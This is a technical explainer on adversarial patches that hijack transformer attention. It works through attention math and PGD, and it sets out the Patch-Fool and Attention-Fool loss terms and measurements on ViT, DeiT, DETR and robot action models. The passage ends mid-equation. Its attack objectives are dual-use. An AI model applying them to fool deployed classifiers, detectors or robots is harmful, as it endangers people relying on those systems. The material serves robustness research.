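# How an adversarial patch captures attention in a transformer

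## Attention, tokens and adversarial patches

A transformer is a neural network that handles its input as a sequence of pieces and lets each piece take in information from all the others. It does this through an operation called attention, which computes how much weight each piece gives to each of the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and engineers have since used it for language models, image classifiers, object detectors and robot control. An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely in order to cause an error. An attacker can target a transformer's attention by choosing pixels that make most pieces of the image give most of their weight to the patch. This is called attention capture, and it causes the content of the patch to displace the content of the scene.

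*Corrupting Attention* (2026) finds the same device in a series of patches against classifiers and detectors. Newer cases involve robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In one such model, OpenVLA, attention repeatedly collapses onto the printable patches described in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026). *DRIFT* (2026) measures the effect in another, π0. The attacked region made up 3.5% of the image. Its share of the attention running from the word "bowl" in the instruction to the image was 1.7% without the patch and 28–33% with it in the opening steps of a failed run. Those figures are averages over the whole model for a single word, so they show a strong pull on attention but not capture in the full sense.

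### From pixels to tokens

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. ViT cuts an image into a grid of squares and treats each square as a token, as a language model does with a word or part of a word. An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares P pixels wide, gives N = HW/P² tokens. Commonly, the image is 224×224 pixels and the squares are 16×16 pixels, which gives a 14×14 grid, or 196 tokens.

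Each square has 256 pixels with three colour values each, making 768 numbers. The model multiplies these by a learned matrix to obtain a vector of fixed length, then adds a second learned vector that encodes the square's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the squares as it passes through the network. The classifier uses only the class token's final state to label the image.

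### Queries, keys and values

An attention head uses three learned matrices to compute three shorter vectors from each token. The query represents the kind of content the token should take in, the key determines which queries the token matches, and the value is the content that the token passes on. To compare token i with token j, the head takes the dot product of query i and key j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, and divides it by √d, where d is the length of the vectors. This gives the attention logit, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits of each query and divides by their total:

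aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The result aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that query i gives to key j. The output for token i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Dividing by √d brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, the dot products of long vectors would grow so large that softmax would give nearly all the weight to one key. Its gradients would then almost vanish, and training would stall.

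A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and combines their outputs. It then applies a small feed-forward network to each token separately. Both steps add their result to the token's existing vector through a residual connection. ViT-Base, the smallest of the original models, has 12 layers of 12 heads, with d = 64 in each head, so it computes 144 sets of attention weights for every image.

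The feed-forward network works on one token at a time, so information in one square can reach another square or the class token only through attention. The residual connection partly protects against the attack, because a captured head adds foreign content to a token without erasing what was there. The harm depends on how large the addition is relative to the original.

### Rows sum to one, columns need not

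The weights of one head form a square table, the attention matrix, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Softmax makes every row sum to 1. No step in the computation does anything comparable for the columns. Here is an invented example with four tokens, in which an attacker controls the fourth:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Key 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
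| Query 2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Query 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| Query 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Column sum | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 3.55 |

Each row still sums to 1, but the fourth column holds 3.55 of the 4 units of attention in the table. All four outputs consist mostly of the value of token 4, so the head now sends nearly the same vector to every position.

Dividing a column sum by the number of queries gives the key share, the average weight that a key receives. In the toy table the fourth key has a share of 0.89. With 197 tokens the shares average 1/197, or about 0.5%, for any image, but a single key's share can range from almost 0% to almost 100%. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add up the column sums over heads to measure how much each token contributes to the others, and they place their patch on the token that scores highest. *STRAP-ViT* (2026),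 a paper on defences, describes the attack as inflating one column.

An attacker who alters one token changes one row and one column of logits in the first layer, or 393 of 38,809 entries. The row affects only what the altered token takes in. The column is the useful part to the attacker because it places the altered token's key in the softmax of every other token in the image, without the attacker having to alter those tokens.

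### How large a lead one key needs

How far ahead must a key be to win a given weight? Suppose that one key has logit s for some query and that the other n − 1 keys all have logit s − Δ. The leading key then receives

a = exp(s) / [exp(s) + (n − 1)·exp(s − Δ)] = 1 / [1 + (n − 1)·exp(−Δ)]

and solving for the lead gives

Δ = ln((n − 1)a / (1 − a))

For a 224×224 image, n is 197. A 384×384 image, the other common size, has 576 squares and n = 577.

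| Weight on the leading key | Lead needed, n = 197 | Lead needed, n = 577 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 11.0 |

To take half the attention, the leading key's exponential has to equal the other 196 combined. If the other scores are equal, the leading score must therefore exceed them by ln 196, or about 5.3. Going from half to 99% requires a further ln 99, about 4.6, at any sequence length. The required lead grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens, which helps the attacker. The larger image has almost three times as many tokens competing for attention, but this raises the required lead by only 1.1.

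In practice, the other keys have different logits. The formula remains exact if Δ is measured from the logarithm of the average of their exponentiated logits, which lies between their mean logit and their highest. One strong, legitimate match raises this level, so the patch needs a higher logit to capture the same share of that query's attention.

The table's last row corresponds to the success criterion in a controlled experiment from *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022), which required at least 95% of the queries to give the attacker's key a weight of 0.99 or more. If the logits had variance 1, as in the idealised argument for the √d scaling, a lead of 9.9 would be extremely unlikely for one query, and capture requires it for nearly all of them at once. An attacker who can do this must be exploiting some regularity in the queries of trained models.

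### The attacker and the tools

Most early attacks on image models changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped that restriction and completely overwrote part of the picture. They trained a single patch over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in scenes outside the training set. When they placed a printed patch on a table with a banana, one classifier's output changed from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. Brown and colleagues believed that a classifier learns to pick out the most salient item because it must give each image one label, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. They expected an object detector to report a toaster at the patch and to be unaffected elsewhere. In a transformer, the patch may also affect how the rest of the image is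 processed, because every token can draw on the patch from the first layer on.

Most work on attention capture assumes a narrower threat model (what the attacker knows and may do). Lovisotto and colleagues fix the patch's position in advance and optimise its pixels for one image at a time. In this white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. *PatchCleanser* (2021) notes that the earliest patch attacks assumed this access too. The patch may be conspicuous. In the standard test it is token-aligned, meaning it covers exactly one 16×16 square, which is 0.5% of a 224×224 image and 0.17% of a 384×384 one. The attacker can then set all 768 numbers from which the model builds that token, within the ordinary range of pixel values.

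This attacker is deliberately strong. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) set aside universal patches and attacks without access to the model because both rarely succeed with such a small patch. Results for a single token therefore describe the worst case for a defender and are less informative about a sticker that has to work in any scene.

To find the pixels, attackers mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse; the usual choice is the cross-entropy, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. Starting from random pixels p, the attacker repeats one update:

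p ← clip(p + α·sign(∇ₚL), 0, 1)

The gradient ∇ₚL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. Each step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value outside the permitted range back into it. The procedure is called descent because it is equivalent to descent on the negative of the loss. Lovisotto and colleagues start with α = 8/255 and take 250 steps against classifiers, while Gu and colleagues take 10,000 steps of 2/255.

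Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that an attacker using only gradients would not do much better than PGD. They tested faint changes spread across whole images from two datasets of very small pictures, so their results do not show how well PGD finds patches against a transformer.

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Gu and colleagues instead report the fooling rate, the percentage of initially correct images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. If a model classifies 80% of clean images correctly and the attack fools it on 60% of those, its robust accuracy is 32%. Both measures depend on the attack as well as the model. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy, so a high score may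 mean that the attack was weak.

### The dispute over vision transformers

When vision transformers appeared, researchers compared them with the older convolutional networks, which analyze an image using small local filters. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) found transformers at least as robust, given enough training data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) and *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found them more robust. All three papers relied mainly on small changes across the whole image. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested universal patches and also found transformers more robust.

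Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons mixed up the effects of architecture, model size and training method. They matched a small transformer with a convolutional network of similar size and attacked both with textured patches covering up to 10% of the image. The transformer kept 47.7% accuracy and the convolutional network 19.7%. When they retrained the convolutional network with two of the transformer's data-augmentation techniques, its accuracy rose to 52.4%. Shao and colleagues preferred to compare models that their designers had tuned separately, arguing that a shared training recipe may favour one architecture. Still, the retraining result strongly suggests that much of the transformer's apparent advantage against patches came from its training method.

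None of this work used a patch designed to exploit attention. Fu and colleagues suspected that transformers' reputation for robustness rested on attacks built for convolutional networks. Their paper and those by Gu and colleagues and Lovisotto and colleagues challenged that reputation in 2021–22, using white-box patches the size of a single token. Each group reported conditions in which transformers were easier to attack than convolutional networks.

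## How one key can match almost every query

An attacker who wants a logit lead of about 10 with nearly every query in a head must get it with a single key vector. In trained models, the queries of a head often share a large common component, so a key aligned with that component scores well with almost all of them. If the queries pointed in unrelated directions, a key that scored well with some would score badly with others.

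### The mean query

Let q̄ be the average of the n queries in a head, and write each query as qᵢ = q̄ + rᵢ, where the remainders rᵢ sum to zero. The attention logit then splits into two parts:

sᵢⱼ = q̄·kⱼ/√d + rᵢ·kⱼ/√d

The part with q̄ adds the same amount to key j's logit for every query, and this amount equals the average of column j of the logits. The part with rᵢ depends on the query and averages to zero down the column.

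If an attacker moves key j by a vector δ, its logit for query i changes by q̄·δ/√d + rᵢ·δ/√d, where q̄ is the mean query and rᵢ is query i minus that mean. For a move of fixed length, the average logit rises most when δ points along q̄. For example, the queries (3, 1), (3, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 0) have mean (3, 0), and moving a key by (2, 0) raises its dot products with them by 6, 6, 8 and 4. Subtracting the mean from each query leaves (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the same move then changes the dot products by 0, 0, 2 and −2. When the mean is zero, the changes from any move sum to zero, so the key's dot product with some queries can rise only if it falls with others.

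Moving the key in the direction of the mean query raises its dot product with every query if the mean is long enough compared with the scatter of the queries around it. If the mean is comparatively short, the move lowers the dot product for close to half the queries.

The centre of the keys, by contrast, does not affect the attention weights. Adding one vector c to every key changes all the logits in row i by the same amount, qᵢ·c/√d, and adding a constant to a whole row does not change its softmax. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) uses this fact to prove that the key bias, a constant vector that many models add to every key, is redundant. *SageAttention* (2024), a method for computing attention with 8-bit numbers, relies on it too. The keys it handles consist of a large vector shared by all tokens plus a small signal specific to each,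 so it subtracts the average key before rounding.

Adding a constant c to every query adds c·kⱼ/√d to every score in column j, which favours some keys over others. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) isolates this term for the query bias and describes it as attention based solely on the content of the key.

### A controlled experiment

Lovisotto and colleagues studied the weakness in an artificial attention head whose properties they could vary one at a time. They drew n tokens at random, each with d coordinates of mean μ and variance 1. The query matrix was −w times the identity and the key matrix was w times the identity, so a token x had the query −wx and the key wx. The attacker could change only the first token, by at most ε in any coordinate. As before, the attack had to make 95% of the queries give that token a weight of 0.99. For positive μ, the mean query is −wμ in every coordinate, so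 subtracting ε from every coordinate of the first token is a strong attack.

The smallest ε that worked fell as w, d and μ rose, and a short calculation accounts for all three results. Subtracting ε from each coordinate of the token moves its key by −wε in each coordinate. The key's logit with the query −wxᵢ then rises by w²ε/√d times the sum of the coordinates of xᵢ. That sum has mean μd and standard deviation √d, so

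gain for query i = w²ε(μ√d + zᵢ)

where zᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The μ√d comes from the mean query and the zᵢ from the remainder.

Larger weights multiply the whole gain. A higher dimension increases the shared part relative to the noise, because the contributions along the mean grow in proportion to d, while the random ones partly cancel and grow only as √d. A larger mean also increases only the shared part. With μ = 0 the gain is w²εzᵢ, which is negative for half the queries however large ε is. The 95% rule therefore requires a minimum μ. About one query in twenty has a zᵢ below −1.6, so if μ√d is less than 1.6, the gain is negative for more than 5% of the queries and the attack fails at any ε. With d = 64, the minimum μ is about 0.2.

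When w = 1, μ = 1, d = 64 and n = 197, the average gain is 8ε. For any one query, the rival logits have a standard deviation of about √2. Averaging their exponentials puts their effective level above their mean by half the variance, or about 1. The attacked key's logit must exceed that level by 9.9, so if it starts at the mean, it has to rise by about 10.9. For an average query, this happens at ε ≈ 1.4.

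Other queries need a larger ε. The key's final lead varies across queries with a standard deviation of about 2, because queries differ in zᵢ and in how well they matched the key before the attack. To capture 95% of the queries, the average rise has to exceed 10.9 by about 1.7 standard deviations, or 3.4. Setting the average rise, 8ε, equal to 14.3 gives **ε ≈ 1.8**. The token's random starting point typically shifts this figure by about 0.15 in either direction.

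A change of 1.8 is less than twice the ordinary standard deviation of a coordinate, so no single coordinate looks extreme. Along the mean direction, though, the 64 changes add up to about 14 standard deviations, far outside the range of ordinary tokens. Repeating the estimate for other settings, always with 197 tokens, gives:

| w | μ | d | Average gain | Estimated ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
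| 1 | 1 | 64 | 8ε | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 64 | 4ε | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 16ε | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 256 | 16ε | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 64 | 32ε | 0.9 |

Doubling w quadruples the gain but only halves the required change. It also quadruples the spread of the rival logits, so the attacker has to beat the highest of almost 200 rivals instead of a typical one. As w grows further, the required ε levels off between 0.7 and 0.8. Large weights therefore help the attacker less than the gain formula alone suggests, while a higher dimension has no comparable drawback.

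### Separated clusters

Lovisotto and colleagues explain the effect of μ in terms of clusters. In their artificial head, the centres of the queries and the keys are 2w|μ| apart in each coordinate, while the spread within each group stays at w. Raising μ therefore separates the groups, and it also raised the silhouette score, a standard measure of how distinct two clusters are. When the groups are far apart, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving a key in that direction brings it closer to all of them. If the groups overlap, moving a key towards some queries takes it away from others. The paper also includes a plot from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer, in which a patch moves one key out of the key cluster and towards the queries.

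The separation between queries and keys cannot itself be the cause, although this account is useful as a picture. Adding the same vector to every key could move their cluster onto the queries without changing any attention weight. Reversing the sign of the query matrix in the artificial head also makes the clusters overlap completely, because queries and keys then have identical distributions. Adding ε to every coordinate of the attacked token still yields exactly the same gain, w²ε(μ√d + zᵢ). The attack needs a somewhat larger ε in that case only because each token's query also matches its own key strongly.

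Whether one key can match almost every query depends on how far the centre of the queries lies from the origin, relative to their spread. In the original set-up, the query and key centres sit on opposite sides of the origin, so the distance between the two clusters grows with the mean query and indicates its size. In a plot of a trained model, two distant clusters are weaker evidence of a large mean query, because part of the distance may come from a component shared by all the keys, whose effect softmax cancels.

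### Winning by direction and winning by length

In terms of lengths and the angle between query and key, the logit is

sᵢⱼ = ‖qᵢ‖·‖kⱼ‖·cos θᵢⱼ / √d

*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to separate the roles of the three factors. The length of a query multiplies every logit in its row, so it makes the attention sharper or flatter but cannot change which key ranks first. The ranking depends on the angle and the key's length, and a long key can, in the paper's words, "steal attention globally".

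A key's length multiplies its cosine with each query, so doubling the length doubles a positive logit and makes a negative one twice as negative. A long key therefore draws attention from all queries only if its cosine with each of them is already positive.

In the worked case, the altered key's advantage comes entirely from its direction. An ordinary key has a length of about 11.3 and points away from the mean query, so its logits average −8, and making it longer would lower them. After the attack with ε = 1.8, the altered key's coordinates average −0.8 instead of 1, and its length is about 10.2. It receives 99% of nearly every query's attention even though it is shorter than a typical key. If the sign of the query matrix is reversed, ordinary keys already point towards the mean query, and the attacker succeeds mainly by making one key longer.

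Language models often resemble the first situation. *Q-Filters* (Godey, Devoto and colleagues, 2025) is about predicting which stored keys a language model can discard to save memory. Earlier work had found, surprisingly, that shorter keys receive more attention. The paper's explanation is that in the vast majority of heads, the keys point, on average, against the mean query. The common score is then negative for most keys, and short keys have the least negative scores. Shrinking a key can raise this score only to zero, but reversing the key's direction makes the score positive. An attacker facing such a head should therefore focus on changing the key's direction.

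Training can also produce long keys that an attacker could exploit. Govindarajan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to find the one vector in a sequence that held an answer. In about half the training examples, that vector carried an easily recognised pattern. In a common failure, the model came to rely on the pattern, and the keys of tokens that carried it grew longer during training. An attacker who could put such a pattern in a patch would presumably get a long key with little effort. One family of defences gives all keys the same length, which prevents this attack but not attacks that rely on a key's direction.

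### Do trained models meet the conditions?

Two of the three conditions are easy to check. Dimension is large by design, at 64 in each head of ViT-Base. For the weights, the natural counterpart of w² is the largest singular value of W_QW_Kᵀ, the product of the query and key matrices, which is the greatest factor by which that product can stretch any vector. In the artificial head, every singular value is w². Lovisotto and colleagues measured the largest one in the first six layers of ViT-B (ViT-Base), of DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, and of the transformer encoder in DETR:

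| Layer | ViT-B and DeiT-B, random weights | ViT-B, trained | DeiT-B, trained | DETR, random weights | DETR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 61.0 | 175.3 | 1.27 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 22.7 | 65.9 | 1.29 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11.8 | 54.2 | 1.25 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 5.9 | 45.0 | 1.27 | 45.3 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 4.9 | 29.4 | 1.28 | 49.8 |
| 6 | 1.21 | 4.8 | 28.7 | 1.26 | 29.3 |

Training multiplied the singular value in the first layer by 76 in ViT-B and by 219 in DeiT-B. Trained heads can therefore strongly amplify a change in a token, but only for tokens that lie along the stretched directions. If the mean token has little component in those directions, the large singular value adds little to the shared part of the gain. The singular value also doesn't predict which model is easier to fool. DeiT-B has the larger value in all six layers, but patches fooled it less often than they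 fooled ViT-B in the same paper's tests.

The third condition is that the mean query is well away from zero. Lovisotto and colleagues give architectural reasons to expect this. The normalisation layer before each attention layer rescales every token and then adds the same learned offset to all of them, so the tokens entering the attention layer are generally not centred on zero. Many implementations also add learned biases to the queries and keys. By the cancellation argument, only the query bias can help an attacker, and the offset matters only through its effect on the queries.

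Work from 2025 and 2026 provides more direct measurements, although the researchers mostly wanted to reduce the compute that attention needs and did not run attacks. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) examined DeiT image classifiers. In the deeper layers, the attention maps reduced to a few nearly vertical lines, meaning that most queries attended to the same few keys. The researchers added to each logit a learned score that depended only on the key token. The score was not trained to represent any particular quantity, but it came to approximate the average logit in the token's column, more closely in deeper layers. That average is q̄·kⱼ/√d, where q̄ is the mean query. If q̄ were zero, the average would be zero for every key, and there would be no differences between keys for the score to capture.

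Herr and colleagues also used the score to skip keys. Their models kept 90% of the keys in the first layer and progressively fewer after that, down to 10% in the last, and retained most of their accuracy after retraining. A classifier can therefore work with a ranking of keys that doesn't depend on the query, at least after the model has adapted to it. The effect is strongest late in the network, whereas the singular values of ViT-B and DeiT-B are largest in the first of the layers measured, so the two conditions that favour the attacker may peak at different depths.

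The mean query appears even more prominent in language models. In every head they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, Godey and colleagues found that the average of the queries was clearly non-zero along one direction and close to zero along all perpendicular directions. In most heads, a key's projection onto that direction predicted the attention it received better than the key's length did. The direction also barely changed when they computed it from different collections of text. It seems to depend more on the model than on the input, so an attacker with the weights could compute it once, in advance.

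*TriAttention* (2026) measures how closely the queries align using R, the length of the mean query divided by the average length of the queries. R is 1 if all queries point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are spread evenly in all directions. In the language model Qwen3-8B, R exceeded 0.95 in about 90% of heads, and its average hardly differed between mathematics, coding and chat. In the worked case with μ = 1, R is about 0.7, and it would reach 0.95 at a μ of about 3.

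However, *TriAttention* measured R before Qwen3 applies its rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. This rotation spreads the queries into arcs, so a key that matches queries at one distance may not match those at another. The mean query that a key can exploit is therefore smaller than R suggests. The original ViT avoids this problem because it adds position vectors to its tokens and applies no rotation, but the Qwen3 figures do not carry over to it directly.

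Training seems to produce this geometry. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) followed the text model MultiBERT through training and found that, as attention grew sharper, the mean query and mean key drifted along a shared axis, in similar directions in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. The paper suggests that the need for strong attention patterns could cause similar drift in models for other kinds of data, but its evidence for this comes from text.

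Sharp attention does not require growing keys, either. In *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) trained language models of four to eight layers and found that the keys contracted as attention sharpened. Attention sharpened further when they forced the keys to contract, and softened when they held the keys at their initial dispersion. This is reason to doubt that long keys are the main source of strong attention in trained models, though the models were tiny and read text one character at a time.

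Even when a head meets all three conditions, the attacker has to produce the right key from pixel values. In the artificial head, ε applies directly to the token, but in a real ViT a learned matrix maps the patch to the token, which the normalisation layer then rescales. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the normalised tokens all lie on one ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the model's parameters. The attacker can only choose a point on this surface, so a long key requires a token direction that the key matrix stretches. The same token must also work for the 12 heads in the first layer of ViT-Base, each of which has its own mean query. The geometry makes capture feasible in many heads but does not guarantee that one patch can capture them all.

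### The missing Lipschitz bound

Papers on attention attacks sometimes cite a more general result about sensitivity. A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention has no such constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

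Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let xᵢ be zero. Its dot products with all the other tokens are then zero, so it spreads its attention evenly and its output is the plain average of the tokens. If xᵢ now moves slightly away from zero, its attention begins to tilt towards the tokens at one end of the range. The output changes at the rate

1/n + a·Var(x)

where a is the product of the query and key weights and Var(x) is the variance of the n tokens. Spreading the tokens further apart makes this rate as large as one likes, so no constant K can hold for every input.

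The theorem does not establish attention capture. Its proof concerns how changing a token affects that token's own output through its query, whereas in capture the altered token affects other tokens' outputs through its key. The unbounded rate also requires unbounded tokens. Kim and colleagues note that attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and the permitted pixel range and normalisation layers keep a trained ViT's inputs bounded. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, accordingly describes dot-product attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz. *Corrupting Attention* cites the theorem as motivation for its attack on object detectors but acknowledges that the result concerns a worst-case rate, not any particular perturbation.

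A finite constant is little comfort to a defender if it is very large. For n tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues proved the bound

K ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

where A is the combined query-key matrix divided by √d, V is the value matrix, and the double bars denote the largest singular value. Here R is a length, not the concentration measure from *TriAttention*. In the text models BERT and GPT-2, they found a closely related quantity, which cannot exceed ‖A‖R², to be of the order of 100 to 1,000. Taking ‖A‖R² = 100 with 197 tokens and ‖V‖ = 1, the bound allows the output to move almost 5,000 times as far as the input. It rules out very little that an attacker might want to do with a patch.

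Castin and colleagues' explanation of why the bound grows as √n is more relevant to capture. Under capture, each of the n outputs is almost a copy of one token's value. A small further change to that token then appears in all n outputs, and the combined change, measured as the root of the summed squares, is √n times as large as the change in one output. For 197 tokens, that is a factor of 14. On ordinary text, they measured slower growth in sensitivity, close to the fourth root of n. They obtained the full √n with artificial inputs in which one token stood apart and all the others were identical. The factor describes how much influence a token has after it has captured attention, but does not measure how large a change it needed to do so.

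## Why ordinary attacks miss this weakness, and the objectives that target it

Running PGD on the cross-entropy could in principle produce attention capture, because the gradient covers every path from the patch's pixels to the model's output. In trained transformers, however, most of that gradient comes from the content the patch passes on, and little comes from the attention it receives. Patch-Fool (Fu et al.) and Attention-Fool (Lovisotto et al.) therefore each add a loss term that directly rewards attention to the patch.

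### Two paths through an attention head

Suppose an attacker slightly changes token p. Its value changes by δv, and its logit with the query of some other token i changes by δs. The output for token i then changes by

δoᵢ = a·δv + a(1 − a)·(vₚ − u)·δs

where a is the weight that query i gives to token p, and u is the average of the other tokens' values, weighted by the attention that query i gives them. The formula is a rearrangement of the exact derivative in Castin and colleagues. The term a·δv is the value path: token p sends different content at the same weight. The remaining term is the attention path: the content stays the same, but query i takes more of it and less of everything else.

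Lovisotto and colleagues divided the attention path by the value path, entry by entry, and took the median over tokens and heads. These are averages over 100 images, for models that include ViT-T, a "tiny" version of ViT, and its counterpart DeiT-T:

| Layer | ViT-T | ViT-B | DeiT-T | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.053 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.045 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
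| 10 | 0.308 | 0.061 | 0.082 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 0.442 | 0.249 | 0.212 | 0.104 |

In the first eight layers of the six classifiers measured, the ratio stays between 0.027 and 0.080, so the attention path is typically about 20 times smaller. The ratio grows towards the end of the network, and in the last layer it reaches 0.44 for ViT-T and 0.47 for ViT-S, the small ViT model.

PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a gradient that was small everywhere would not weaken the attack. But the larger of the two contributions to a pixel's gradient decides its sign. If the contributions were independent and normally distributed, and one were 20 times larger, the smaller one would change the sign for about 1.6% of the pixel values, or 12 of the 768 in a patch. In the last layer of ViT-T, where the smaller contribution is 0.44 times the larger, it would change about 13%. Lovisotto and colleagues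 conclude that an ordinary attack treats the attention weights as practically constant.

Ranking the four models in the table by their ratio in layer 12 gives the same order as ranking them by their vulnerability to a patch trained on the cross-entropy alone, from ViT-T, the easiest to fool, to DeiT-B, the hardest. That fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because there are only four models, and they differ in size and training recipe.

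### What softmax accounts for

Lovisotto and colleagues blame softmax for the imbalance. The factor a(1 − a) in the attention path is the derivative of an attention weight with respect to its own logit. It peaks at 0.25, when the key holds half of the query's attention, and falls towards zero on either side:

| Weight a | Derivative a(1 − a) | Logit rise needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0045% | 0.000045 | 10.0 |
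| 1/197, or 0.51% | 0.0051 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | none |

A key whose attention weight starts at e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0045%, gains little from the first few units of added logit. One unit raises the weight to 0.012%, and five raise it to only 0.7%. Nearly all the increase comes after that, and the gradient at the starting point barely reflects it. An average key, with a weight of 1/197, has a derivative about 110 times larger, but still only 1/50 of the peak value.

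This explains why the attention path is small in absolute terms, but not why it is smaller than the value path, which also carries the factor a. When a is small, the ratio between the two depends on how much the patch's content differs from the average and on how strongly a change to the token moves its logit compared with its value. Softmax suppresses the attention path without also suppressing the value path only when a is close to 1, because 1 − a is then near 0.

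The factor of 20 may be partly due to how it was measured. The denominator of the ratio, as Lovisotto and colleagues write it, is the attention matrix multiplied by a matrix of ones. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so every entry of this product is 1, even when the weight on a particular key is small. The ratio therefore describes a whole layer, and the figure for a single patch could be quite different.

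A first-order gradient also misses the gain from changing a key's attention weight and its value together. It has a term for each change but none for their combined effect. The weight multiplies the value, so raising the weight from 1/197 to 90% makes any change in the value affect the output 177 times as much. The attacker sees this benefit only after changing the patch a lot.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov et al., 2025) describes a related problem in training. It bounds the gradients that reach the query, key and value matrices. The bound for the query and key matrices shrinks in proportion to 1/N, for N tokens, when all queries spread their attention evenly, and falls to zero when each query puts all its attention on one key. Gradients for the value matrix need not shrink in either case. An attacker who has fully captured a head therefore gets little further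 gradient through that head's attention weights, but can still refine the content that the patch sends through it.

### Attacks that leave attention out

Fu and colleagues compared the attention maps of DeiT-S, the small DeiT model, before and after attack. A 20-step PGD attack that altered every pixel by at most 0.003 barely changed the maps, while Patch-Fool changed them visibly. Patch-Fool has an advantage because it can set the pixels in its square to any value, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Ordinary patches sometimes draw attention too. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Gu, Tresp and Qin's conventional patch attack had already drawn models' attention to the patch.

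Some attacks deliberately ignore the gradient through the attention weights. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) proposes one called Pay No Attention, which treats these weights as constants when computing the gradient, with the aim of making images on one model that also fool others. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports that images made on ViT-B with a standard attack succeeded 50.9% of the time, averaged over 13 models, and that setting the attention gradient to zero raised this to 60.6%.

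So the attention path, though small, does influence an ordinary attack, steering it towards weaknesses that other models do not share. This hinders an attacker who cannot see the target's weights, but not a white-box attacker, who only has to fool the model at hand.

### Patch-Fool rewards the attention weight

Patch-Fool places its patch on the token with the highest column sum, measured in layer 5 on the clean image. Fu and colleagues prefer an early layer because tokens in later layers have mixed so much that they no longer represent their own squares. However, the position matters little. With a patch trained on the cross-entropy alone, DeiT-B kept 24.8% accuracy when the position was random and 22.1% when it was chosen by attention. This is probably because a square draws attention mostly through its content, which the patch replaces.

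The pixels of the patch then have to maximise

L = L_CE + α · Σ aᵢₚ

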